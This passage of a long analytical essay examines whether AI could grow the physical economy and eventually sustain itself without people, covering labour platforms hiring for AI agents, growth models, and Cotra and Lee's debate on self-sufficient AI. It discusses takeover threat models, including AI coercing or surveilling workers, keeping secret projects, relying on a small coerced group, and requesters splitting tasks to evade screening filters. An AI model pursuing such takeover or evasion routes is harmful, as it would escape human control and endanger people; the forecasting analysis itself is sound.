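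The listings also show how little a worker may know about a task. One automated account hired people to phone organisations, including a public library, and send the answers directly to its software. The site labelled 300 of the 303 requesters in February as human, including every one who posted through a software channel. A worker therefore could not tell whether a person or an AI was hiring, let alone what the answers were for. No legal system recognises an AI as a person, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out, so if a requester refuses to pay, the worker also has to find whoever is behind the agent.

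Simple screening can catch crude abuse. Seven rules, such as searching for requests to create accounts in bulk, flagged 52 of the February listings with one false alarm. But Mehta and Deshkumar warn that a careful requester could reword a task or split it up. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that filters will have to check for combinations of steps that each look harmless on their own. It also cautions against generalising from the early RentAHuman data before other researchers repeat the work on more platforms.

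### Getting people to the right place, and keeping them there

An errand market works best for jobs that almost anyone nearby can do. Repairing a transformer, perhaps at a remote site, requires someone with the right tools and permission to enter. A market with many profiles across 100 countries may still have nobody suitable within a day's travel of the site. Employers solve this by stationing staff where the work is, and Kokotajlo's special zones would involve doing this on a much larger scale. That is feasible for an AI company with money and government support, but hard to do in secret.

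People can also refuse the work or report it. Suppose each worker on a secret project independently has a 1% chance of realising what is going on and telling the authorities. The project then stays secret 37% of the time with 100 workers, and almost never with 1,000. Splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces lowers each worker's chance of realising what it is for, but it requires more workers, and somebody still has to put the pieces together. An openly run business doesn't need this secrecy as long as its work is legal, though its staff can still strike or resign.

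Force would make refusal more dangerous for workers, and AI could watch them through their own headsets far more cheaply than human guards could. But an AI without robots would still need people willing to carry out its threats. Forced workers could also do damage that a camera misses, such as deliberately leaving a bolt loose, because a loose bolt can look exactly like a tight one.

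## Economic growth when some physical work still needs people

AI can make human workers more productive, but nobody can manufacture more workers. Their limited supply is also the main reason rich economies grow slowly today. If a factory has 100 machines and 100 operators, adding another 100 machines without more operators hardly raises output, so building more factories is not worth much. Binder notes that people in the United States consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

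If the owner could also buy operators, in the form of robots and the computers that run them, doubling both machines and operators would double output. The extra output could pay for the next doubling, and growth could continue at a steady rate for as long as materials and energy lasted. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that growth might even speed up, because a larger workforce also has more ideas and everyone can use the same idea at once. Doubling both the machines and the AI workers would then more than double output.

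### How fast machines could copy themselves

Binder estimates the steady rate from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of the metal. He uses the American tables for 2017, the latest detailed set, which cover about 400 industries. Companion tables record how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

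A made-up economy with two industries shows the method. One industry makes materials and the other makes machines. Robots do all the work and count as machines.

- Making $1 of materials a year takes $1 worth of machines.
- Making $1 of machines a year also takes $1 worth of machines, and uses up 50 cents of materials.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose the economy owns $150 worth of machines and uses $50 of them to make materials and $100 to make machines. In a year it produces $50 of materials, exactly enough to make $100 of new machines. Of these, $15 replace worn-out machines and $85 add to the stock. The stock grows at 57% a year, and if new machines start work at once, it doubles in about 15 months. No other split gives faster growth. With $100 of machines making materials and $50 making machines, the economy would be left with $75 of unused materials and grow at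 only 23%.

For 398 industries, the same balance is a matrix equation, x = Ax + Dx + gBx, where x lists each industry's output and g is the growth rate. Per unit of output, A gives the inputs used up, D the replacements for worn-out capital, and B the capital needed. The maximum growth rate is the one value of g for which the equation has a solution with every output positive. Vienneau (2014) explains in *Even If Workers Could Live On Air* that this rate is finite even when labour costs nothing, because machines still take time to produce more machines.

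Solving this equation gives Binder's result that physical output doubles every year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, the technical version of his argument, gives growth rates under a series of assumptions. The table converts these rates into doubling times, and each row adds to the assumptions in the row above.

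| Assumption | Plants run as they do today | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need twice as much capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Equipment takes a month to install, buildings six | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume roughly half of what could be reinvested | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

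In his article, Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. This figure is shorter than either one in the last row, probably because it leaves out the delays and the costlier mining.

Binder also plays down the cost of robots in the article, writing that robots and chips could become ten times as expensive without slowing growth significantly. But in the technical version, that increase raises the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years when plants run as they do today. His central estimate assumes a $30,000 robot that works almost all the time and replaces about four people. A robot that worked only 1,250 hours a year, the total for the BMW pilot, would do about a seventh as much, so each hour of its work would cost about seven times as much. Even a doubling time of 2.1 years means growth of 39% a year, so expensive robots alone would not prevent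 explosive growth.

Tables in dollars can also hide a shortage of one component, such as the precision gears that limit humanoid production. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* suggested that advanced computer chips could be the main obstacle. Binder replied that chips make up too little of the capital stock to be the main obstacle, and that industry can offset long lead times by building more capacity. He added that he had not investigated the question in detail.

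### Getting from today's economy to a fast-growing one

The maximum rate requires the right mix of industries, like the $50 and $100 split in the example. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output today but would make up 17% in an economy growing at that rate, and construction would rise from 5% to about 20%. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* estimates how long this change would take if people's consumption never fell below its present level.

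Machinery and metals double within months, but energy is slower because power stations need so much capital. Binder treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's physical size. Energy output takes 4.3 years to double if plants run as they do today and 2.4 years if they run around the clock, or about four years with realistic construction delays. The next doubling takes roughly two years. Energy output would therefore grow by about 19% a year on average at first, which is short of explosive, and then by about 40% a year.

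More saving would speed up growth only until the economy reinvests about 70% of its output. After that, growth depends on how quickly the machinery industry itself can expand. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most, because people are using most of them and houses wouldn't help much in building factories.

Growth could be faster if firms also changed their methods. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* puts the doubling time at four to eight months if firms drop offices and driver's cabs, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and revive older methods that need more labour but less capital. Delays matter much more at that speed. If machines produce 80% of their own value in new machines each year, the stock doubles in ten months when new machines start work at once, and in 14 months when each takes six months to install. If the machines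 become twice as productive, the stock doubles in five months without the delay and in eight and a half months with it. A six-month wait for a human crew would have the same effect as the installation delay.

### Forethought's robot doubling times

Forethought reaches a similar starting speed with simpler estimates. In the second stage of the industrial explosion it describes, after AI-directed human labour has reached its limits, robots run factories that make more robots and more factories, so the system as a whole copies itself even though no single robot does.

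One of Forethought's estimates starts from American manufacturing, which produces value equal to about half its physical capital each year. At that rate, it would take two years to produce as much capital as it already has. Better management by AI could reduce this to a year or less. The other estimate starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to one to two years because building factories very quickly is expensive, then shortens it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

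The main text of the note therefore gives an initial doubling time of about a year, while its appendix concludes that it would be "a few years". Either would be much faster than the last doubling of the world's robots, which took six years.

Forethought expects the doublings to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. In related industries, costs typically halve after production has doubled between one and five times, and robots that cost half as much to make could multiply twice as fast. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take 18 months in total, the three after that nine months, and so on. Any number of doublings would then take less than six years in total.

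Forethought puts the eventual limit at a doubling time of days or weeks, citing fruit fly populations, which can double in days, and rat populations, which can double in about six weeks. But at this pace, robots would have to double 18 times, a 260,000-fold increase, for their doubling time to fall from one year to about six days. That is a very long extrapolation from price data on products such as chemicals and electronics. Forethought also warns that one type of equipment whose cost fell more slowly could hold back the rest.

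### If one task in 20 still needs people

Both estimates assume that robots can already do all the work, so they also assume the premises about control and hardware. Binder writes that predictions of slow growth implicitly assume that full automation will not happen. He says this assumption may be right, but is "a claim about technology rather than economics". A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, thought the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives little idea of how likely one is.

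Binder also argues that if automation left one task in 20 to people, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He thinks someone would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

A simple model shows what this reply depends on. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, with one worker on each. Machines take over 95 of the tasks and can do unlimited amounts of them, while the other five still need people. How far output can rise depends on how many of the 95 displaced workers move to those five tasks, and on how well more of one task can make up for less of another.

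Economists measure the latter with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like the frame and wheels of a bicycle, and the scarcest task determines output. At 0.5, producers can partly make up for a scarce task with more of the others, but cannot do without it. Above 1, they can do without it altogether. If y is the amount of each task that gets done, output is

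Y = (average of y^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

At the start every y is 1, so Y is 1 too.

If one task's output cannot substitute for another's, total output Y equals the smallest task output y. In an example with 100 tasks and one worker on each, machines take over 95 tasks. If the displaced workers stay at home, each remaining task still has one worker, and total output does not rise, however much the machines produce. If all 95 move to the five remaining tasks, each task has 20 workers, and total output rises 20-fold.

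With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes 1 divided by the average of 1/y. For the automated tasks, 1/y shrinks to zero. If the displaced workers stay at home, 1/y is 1 for the other 5% of tasks, so the average is 0.05 and output rises 20-fold. If they all move to those tasks, y rises to 20 there, so the average is 0.05 × 1/20 = 0.0025 and output rises 400-fold.

More generally, if a share s of tasks needs people, output can rise by a factor of (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ)) when no displaced workers move to those tasks and (1/s)^(1/(1−σ)) when they all do. The table also includes cases in which only some of them move.

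| Elasticity of substitution | Nobody moves | A tenth move | Half move | All move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.9 | 10.5 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 10 | 38 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 58 | 210 | 400 |

Binder's 20-fold growth is the top right figure. It rests on a cautious assumption about substitution between tasks and an optimistic assumption that every displaced worker moves to a new job and does it as well as the people already there. If nobody moved and tasks could not substitute for one another, there would be no explosive growth even with machines doing 95% of the work.

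All of these figures are ceilings. A 20-fold rise is about 4.3 doublings, and a 400-fold rise is about 8.6. When tasks can partly substitute for each other, output approaches the ceiling slowly. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and all workers move to the tasks that still need people, a 400-fold increase in the automated tasks would raise output about 205-fold, roughly half the 400-fold ceiling.

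The ceiling rises as engineers automate more of the remaining tasks. With no substitution, halving the share that needs people doubles the ceiling, so an economy that had reached its ceiling could keep doubling every year only if that share halved every year. Anthropic estimates that over 50 years, robots became able each year to do about 2% of the physical work they could not yet do. At that rate, the ceiling would rise by only about 2% a year. But few engineers worked on robots in that period, and they had little help from AI. An economy that had already grown tenfold, with AI doing the research, should automate the remaining tasks much faster. Binder's optimism about the last tasks is reasonable, but it depends on the same premises about control and hardware as the rest of his argument.

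It also matters which tasks still need people. If people had to do a quarter of all construction work and nothing else, that would be about 1% of the work in today's American economy but 5% in the fastest-growing one, judging by construction's share of output. Childcare and nursing would not count at all.

### How many workers could move

Skill is probably the biggest obstacle to moving people into the remaining work. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes as well as how many. Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but employment and wages changed differently in the two occupations. When automation removes the simpler parts of a job, the remaining work takes more expertise, and fewer people can do it.

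Robots would probably take over predictable physical work first, which would leave people with the repairs and refits where AI coaching helps least. Training people for this work also takes time, and an economy that doubles every year would grow fourfold during a two-year course.

Workers also have to live near the work, and the best sites for new factories may be on empty land far from any city. Workers who have families or own homes may refuse to move there, especially if they expect robots to take over the job within a few years.

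Working hours are another limit. In Binder's faster scenarios, plants run 168 hours a week, so a post that must always be staffed needs at least four people on 40-hour weeks. If they have only a few minutes of work per shift, they spend the rest of it waiting. A task that takes up 5% of working time can therefore occupy far more than 5% of the workforce, unless several plants are close enough to share staff.

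High wages would overcome some of these obstacles. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out that the tasks left to people can become more valuable as the tasks around them disappear. If output depended on electricians, their pay would rise enormously, and many people would retrain or relocate. Firms would also have a strong reason to design plants that needed fewer electricians. If half of the displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks, output could rise about tenfold, even without any substitution between tasks. If only a tenth moved, output could rise slightly less than threefold, and the boom would end after about one and a half doublings.

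### Why many economists expect slower growth

Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back everything else. In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that these tasks could limit the effect of AI on growth, but that growth could still explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how strong the effect is.

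Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. Most studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital find values below 1, often between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks should be lower still. They also cite the history of computing. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it.

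With an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited amounts of all cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. For this estimate, Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive workers earn a third of GDP and that nothing else changes. If all the displaced workers moved into physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula gives a gain of about 48%, even without new machines. That would be a large one-time gain but not explosive growth, because the amount of physical labour would only double.

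Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over several decades. If automation continues at its historical pace across American business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Growth in the model then keeps accelerating without limit, and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

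So the weak links do not rule out an explosion in this model, and the disagreement is mostly about how soon machines can do the last tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post responding to Jones, puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because automation could come earlier than Jones considers. Jones and Tonetti base even their faster scenario on the record of the computer industry from 1987 to 2017, when no AI could write its own software or control a robot. Their results are therefore a poor guide to a world in which AI can already do nearly everything, though they are a useful warning if robots improve at an ordinary pace.

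The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for decades are rewiring a renovated building, calming a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. All of these count towards GDP, but hardly any matter for making steel and machine tools. Binder forecasts physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because prices would change too much. The number of factories and power stations could double every year while measured GDP grew far more slowly, because expensive human services would make up much of it. Physical output is a better measure of military power than GDP, but a worse measure of how well people live.

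The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) similarly distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work without slowing growth. This explains how growth could continue in the kindergarten example, but not in the building site example, because Restrepo assumes AI that can do all economically valuable work.

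A more direct challenge to the weak-link models is that tasks may substitute for one another much more easily than an elasticity of 0.3 implies. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* classifies 34% of American job tasks as possible to do remotely, and models a scenario in which AI does all of them while robots make no progress. Half of the displaced workers move to the remaining jobs. With an elasticity of 0.5, GDP roughly doubles. The leftover-task formula gives almost the same result, a factor of 1.9 (1/0.66 from automation times 1.26 from the extra workers). With an elasticity of 10, GDP grows more than tenfold, because remote work can then replace most physical work.

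The evidence for such a high elasticity is weak. Epoch AI points out that American GDP fell by only about 9% in early 2020, although roughly a third of workers switched to working from home. But the jobs that moved home were the easiest to do there, while drivers, builders and warehouse staff mostly had to keep working in person, so the episode provides little evidence of whether more office work could replace physical work. Epoch AI also uses estimates that put the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers at around 4, but many skilled workers, such as surgeons and electricians, work with their hands, so the split between skilled and unskilled work doesn't match the split between office and physical work.

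Elasticities estimated from past data may still be too low for the long run. They mostly reflect how firms with existing factories and products responded to modest changes in wages. In a severe shortage of electricians, firms could build new plants with plug-in wiring instead of repairing old ones. Such redesign would take time and would not work for everything, but it would raise the ceiling even if robots never learned to rewire an old building. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that many objections to explosive growth name a bottleneck without quantifying it. The leftover-task model makes quantifying it easier for physical work, since its inputs are the share of tasks that need people, how fast that share is falling, the elasticity, and the number of workers who can move.

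### A lower ceiling, a slower rate or a later start

Work that robots cannot do could affect growth in three ways. If some essential tasks always needed people, output would reach a ceiling. If robots were expensive, wore out quickly or often had to wait for human crews, output would keep growing but more slowly. And if robots could not work on building sites until several years after AI had mastered office work, rapid growth would start later. The table compares these cases with an economy that doubles every year from the moment AI can do all cognitive work. It ignores limits on energy and materials, which would matter long before output reached the largest figures.

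| | Output after 3 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 8 times | 1,024 times | 1 million times |
| Ceiling of 20 times | 8 times | 20 times | 20 times |
| Doubling every two years | 2.8 times | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| Start five years later | No change | 32 times | 33,000 times |

Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error", since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for a forecast of the whole century. But a five-year delay after AI had visibly mastered cognitive work would give governments and workers time to prepare, and five years is a long time in politics. The delay could also decide a contest between countries. By Binder's arithmetic, a country with a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year would produce four times as much as its rival.

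A ceiling would be hard to detect early, because output in the table grows just as fast in the first few years with a ceiling as without one. Incomes might give an earlier warning. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if some tasks always need people, workers' share of national income eventually rises towards 100%, because all output depends on the few tasks only they can do. If machines take over every task, workers' share falls to zero. Rapidly rising pay for electricians and pipefitters during a robot boom would therefore be a sign of a worker shortage.

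## When AI could keep itself running without people

An economy can grow quickly for years while people still do a few essential jobs. If everyone died, machines would have to do all of those jobs or eventually stop. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed forecasting a milestone, the point when machines could do them all, because people were using the term AGI so loosely that some thought it had already arrived. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems and the supporting chips, power stations, factories and robots that could together keep copying themselves indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead".

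The most urgent work would be maintaining the power lines, generators and buildings that house the chips, all of which robots would have to repair and eventually replace. The AI systems could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that they would need new hardware. Robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build data centres and power stations. Over longer periods, the AI systems would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect the equipment from geomagnetic storms.

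Without staff, most power grids would probably fail within days or weeks, long before the AI systems' chips wore out. A few systems could last longer on solar panels, which have a design life of 25 to 30 years, while a handful of robots collected spare chips from data centres that had shut down. This group would not become self-sufficient unless it learned to make chips before the last usable ones wore out.

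Cotra's definition requires the machines to be in place already. If everyone died while people were still maintaining the power stations, AI that could do all the work might not be able to build enough robots in time. Cotra doubts that this gap between ability and use would last more than a couple of years in the AI industry, which has few regulators and adopts new technology readily. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could take over its work. This is plausible for chip designers and data centres, but less so for electricity networks, which are heavily regulated, and for mines that sell most of their output to other industries.

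### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), Cotra measures how far a sector depends on people by asking what would happen to its output without them. For example, if a sector makes 100 units a year with people and AI together, the question is how many it would make with AI alone.

| Milestone | Condition |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, output is above zero |
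| Parity | Output falls less without people than without AI |
| Supremacy | Without people, output is above 100 |

Farming is her example of a sector that has not reached adequacy. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machines, but they would fall by 100% without people, because no tractor plants and harvests a crop by itself. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner adds cost without improving play. At parity, people can still matter a great deal. If a sector's output fell from 100 to 40 without people and to 5 without AI, it would be past parity, but losing its people would still reduce its output by 60%.

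Cotra applies the scale separately to AI research and AI production. Research means designing and training better models. Production covers chips, chip factories, the firms that equip them, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. In April 2026 she thought research was very close to adequacy and might already have reached it. A company could even reach supremacy in research while people still built all of its data centres.

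Self-sufficiency requires slightly more than adequacy in production, because output also has to replace equipment as it wears out. Suppose that industry with people adds 60% a year to the stock of chips and power plants, while 15% of the stock wears out. If output without people were a tenth of its former level, industry would add only 6% a year, and the stock would shrink. Output would have to stay above a quarter of its former level for the stock, and with it the AI population, to grow.

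Cotra expects production to follow research quickly. On Planned Obsolescence, she argues that AI systems produced by automated research would need far less data to learn new skills, such as robot control, mining and electrical engineering. The main tasks left would then be deploying AI widely enough and manufacturing enough machines for it to operate. That could still take years, given the limits on gears and factory construction that Denain and Rivière found.

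### Ten years or fifty

In January, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. The Redwood Research post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares her median forecasts for parity with its author's. Cotra and Lee give very different dates for self-sufficiency in their conversation.

| | Cotra | Redwood Research | Lee |
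|---|---|---|---|
| Parity in AI research | Early 2030 | Early 2031 | No figure |
| Parity in AI production | Mid-2032 | Late 2034 | No figure |
| Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years | No figure | Under 10% within 20 years; median 50 years; 10–20% never |

Redwood's late-2034 milestone requires fully autonomous manufacturing, and it is harder to reach than Cotra's because it also covers the ability to win wars. The post warns against subtracting one median from another to find the expected wait. Each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up, which pushes the later median further out. For two of the post's other milestones, the medians are about 3.5 years apart, but the author expects a typical wait of only about 1.75 years. The 2.5-year gap between Cotra's medians probably overstates the typical wait too.

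Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, so he and Cotra disagree mostly about automating physical work. Lee expects this to be slow because delivery robots and driverless cars spread more slowly than he had expected. Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent.

They also disagree about whether today's robots are limited by their software or their hardware. If the hardware is inadequate, the growth in humanoid production so far is a poor guide to when AI could keep itself running without people.

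Lee's worry that fragile robots would never pay for themselves matters less here, because a self-sufficient AI population would not need to make a profit. If each robot needed eight hours of repair and $500 of parts a week, one that worked 160 hours a week could maintain 20 others, so about 5% of the fleet would work full-time on repairs. Parts would be a heavier burden, because they would cost $26,000 a year per robot, close to the $30,000 price of a new one. Industry would have to make parts worth nearly as much as the whole fleet every year to keep it running. Lee accepts that AI could manage with such robots if it needed only a thousand of them, but he thinks it would need far more.

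One reason is that the work is spread over many places. Lee mentions logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. If a machine at a mine in Chile can do 99% of the work, somebody still has to be at that mine for the rest. Keeping one person present around the clock at each of 10,000 sites would take roughly 40,000 people. Distance also slows the building of new sites. Kaveh, a physicist, argues in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) that nobody could duplicate global supply chains overnight, because hauling enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time.

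However, Lee is partly counting the needs of human civilisation, and AI systems would not need food, clothes or hospitals. Today's supply chains cross the world because that is cheap, but AI systems could accept slower or more expensive chips in exchange for fewer suppliers. This would reduce the number of sites needed, but people would have to design and build the simpler supply chain before they disappeared, or robots would have to do it afterwards with whatever they had left.

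The two also expect different machines to do the work. Lee thinks specialised robots with human helpers will usually be cheaper, so companies would automate 95–99% of a job, hire people for the rest, and expand the whole system. Automation could spread for decades without removing the need for people. He therefore treats humanoids as an early warning. If humanoids took over a growing share of jobs, he could imagine that share reaching 100% after a decade or so.

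Cotra cares less about the type of machine, as long as robots take over more of the work that AI depends on. She does think the last tasks will need general-purpose robots, and she expects physical work to be automated in the same way as mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with specialised methods, but models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time, once developers trained them on a very broad range of text. If robots follow that pattern, the slow pace of automating one task after another is a poor guide to how fast the last few percent will be automated. The jump in robot control since GPT-6 Astra is some evidence for her view. The evidence is weaker by Lee's test, because few humanoids do ordinary jobs yet.

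### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even with enough good robots, AI might not know how to do the work. Lee thinks it quite possible that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is not written down, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a certain fault. Lee expects to find such knowledge throughout the economy.

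Cotra replies that AI would already have gained much of this knowledge on the job, because companies can profit by training AI to do what the Taiwanese specialist does. She also argues that AI may become so good at learning that it wouldn't need such training. Faced with an unfamiliar task, it would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The first reply depends on whether anyone has a reason to automate the job. Collier, their interviewer, suggested that the incentive is strong in chip factories, since the United States lacks trained people to staff new ones. Lee was unsure, because he assumed machines already do most of the routine work there and people mainly fix them. Automation might therefore save wages without producing many more chips. Cotra answered that the aim would be to build more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC,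 the Taiwanese manufacturer, can make, and she expects the pressure to increase.

Lee wondered whether the real obstacle to making chips in America is that Taiwanese know-how is hard to transfer. If so, that supports Cotra's reply more than Lee's own argument, because chip makers would have a strong reason to record what their experts know. Workers who wore cameras and took advice from AI would also be showing it how they do their jobs. Collier's other question is harder to answer, because a chip factory depends on many suppliers of obscure parts and chemicals, and nobody may find it worthwhile to train an AI on the work of a firm with 30 employees. The AI would then have to learn that work by trial and error after the employees had gone.

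How fast it could do so depends on how long each trial takes. A faulty adjustment to a pump shows up in minutes, but a wafer spends weeks or months going through hundreds of steps, and some faults appear only in the finished chip. If each trial took 12 weeks and the AI needed ten in a row, fixing one such fault would take more than two years. The AI could shorten this by testing many settings at once and measuring wafers along the way, as chip makers do now, and by using the records that the machines keep. But a smarter AI could not avoid the wait altogether, and its existing chips would be wearing out in the meantime.

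In Lee's thought experiment, all the experts vanish at once and nobody has recorded what they know. This is a strong argument against AI becoming self-sufficient suddenly, soon after it masters computer work, but a weaker one against Cotra's forecast, in which AI spends years taking over the experts' jobs while they are still there to correct it.

### How many people AI still needs

AI might need far fewer people long before it could do without them entirely. Cotra therefore suggests tracking how many people would be needed to keep a given number of AI systems running, and whether those people would need special skills. Lee accepts that this weaker milestone would come much earlier. He thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could affordably do everything, although he hopes those people would refuse.

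Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people AI systems would need in the future. Cotra guessed that today's systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee did not object. She asked whether millions of robots might one day need only thousands of human helpers. Lee said no, because there are so many scattered jobs, but he did not know whether the number would be millions or hundreds of millions.

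Millions of essential workers would be harder for an AI to control than a few thousand. Millions live in many countries, under many governments, and can strike or stay at home. They also need farms, schools and hospitals, so an AI that depended on them would have to keep much of human society going. A few thousand could live in one town, with stores of food. Cotra points out that if an AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group, willing or coerced, could be enough to support a takeover.

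Cutting the number of people AI depends on from 20 million to 2,000 would mean halving it about 13 times. To reach zero within Cotra's ten years, the number would have to halve about every five months. It need not fall that smoothly, since one capable general-purpose robot design could replace people in thousands of jobs at once. Growth in the industry would counteract this decline. If automation halves the labour needed per chip while the industry makes twice as many chips, AI depends on just as many people as before.

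Nobody has done the survey that Cotra would like to see, which would trace every step from the mine to the data centre and record what people and robots do at each. She suggests starting with TSMC and the power industry. A simple headcount would miss several things:

- Some jobs can wait. A data centre can go for months without new chips but not without cooling, so the survey would have to record how soon each step fails without its staff.
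- Some workers are easy to replace. An AI could coach a new labourer in days, but only a handful of people may be able to repair a certain lithography machine.
- Location matters, because spare technicians in Taiwan are no help to a mine in Chile.
- The workers depend on other people, such as the farmers who feed them.

The number of people needed would also depend on how many AI systems they had to keep running. Running half as many systems would not halve the number of people, because a plant that makes lithography machines needs most of its staff however few machines it makes. The number could be much smaller over short periods. A small group that kept the power on might support existing AI systems for several years, until the chips failed. The survey would therefore have to give separate figures for keeping AI running for a year, for replacing what wears out, and for growth.

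### Machines that grow

AI might not need robots of steel and plastic to become self-sufficient. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratories to make small, at least partly biological machines that copy themselves. These could be microscopic or, at the extreme, built molecule by molecule, which is what people usually mean by nanotechnology. In her January essay, she says AI might eventually run on such machines after a long period of growth, but in the conversation with Lee, she says they might arrive before self-sufficient robots.

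The best argument for this route is that living things already do much of what it requires. Bacteria can copy themselves within hours, using common elements such as carbon and oxygen, and they need no gears, quartz mines or spare parts from another continent. Lee makes a related point about why robots may never match the human body. A cut finger heals, and he does not think anyone knows how to manufacture a material that does the same. He adds that aircraft beat birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Lee sees this as a reason to expect long delays, while Cotra thinks the advantages of biology are a reason AI might adopt it.

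Machines that copy themselves would be useful to AI systems only if they also followed instructions and produced something those systems need, such as electricity or computing hardware. Bacteria copy themselves but cannot run an AI model or repair a power station, and no organism in nature builds an industrial economy on command. The machines would also have to work outside the laboratory, where temperature and food supply vary and other organisms compete with them. A machine that makes billions of copies of itself will make some with errors, and natural selection would favour any that copied themselves faster by skipping the useful work.

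To settle these questions, researchers would have to build candidate machines and test whether they work as predicted, whether later generations still do, and whether the process still works when scaled up from a dish to a large tank. People could do this work in ordinary laboratories, so the early stages would not depend on robots that can handle messy places. Experiments with fast-growing cells can give results in hours or days, whereas a wear test on a robot hand takes weeks. But a design may need many rounds of experiments, and nobody knows how many an AI could skip by predicting the results.

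That is where Cotra and Lee differ most on this route. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring such disagreements by how many years of technical progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring once AI did all the intellectual work of science. A technology 100 years away at the human pace would arrive in 50 years if AI doubled the pace, and in one year if AI made research 100 times faster. Cotra describes a fast view, in which centuries of progress take months or even days, and a slow view, in which they take years because AI first has to automate the physical industry that this progress depends on. Many sceptics expect AI to speed up research only modestly.

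Experts who worry about AI also disagree among themselves. Cotra told Rob Wiblin in October 2025 that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes one extreme view, in which a superintelligence appears suddenly and can invent nanotechnology almost at once. Others expect similar technology eventually, but only after intermediate stages. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably develop such a different kind of technology, but that it could take decades.

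Bacteria show that fast self-copying is physically possible, but not how long it would take to design a version that could sustain AI. Cotra is therefore right that it is hard to give this route a very low probability, though a high one is just as hard to defend. Her ten-year forecast does not depend on a high probability for this route, because she bases the forecast on the automation of today's industry and on more intelligent AI.

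## What an AI takeover would need in the physical world

Self-sufficiency matters most in a takeover that eliminates people. An AI that only took power over people could leave the repairs to them, much as human rulers do. A shortage of capable robots therefore protects people more from being eliminated than from being ruled.

### Three grades of takeover

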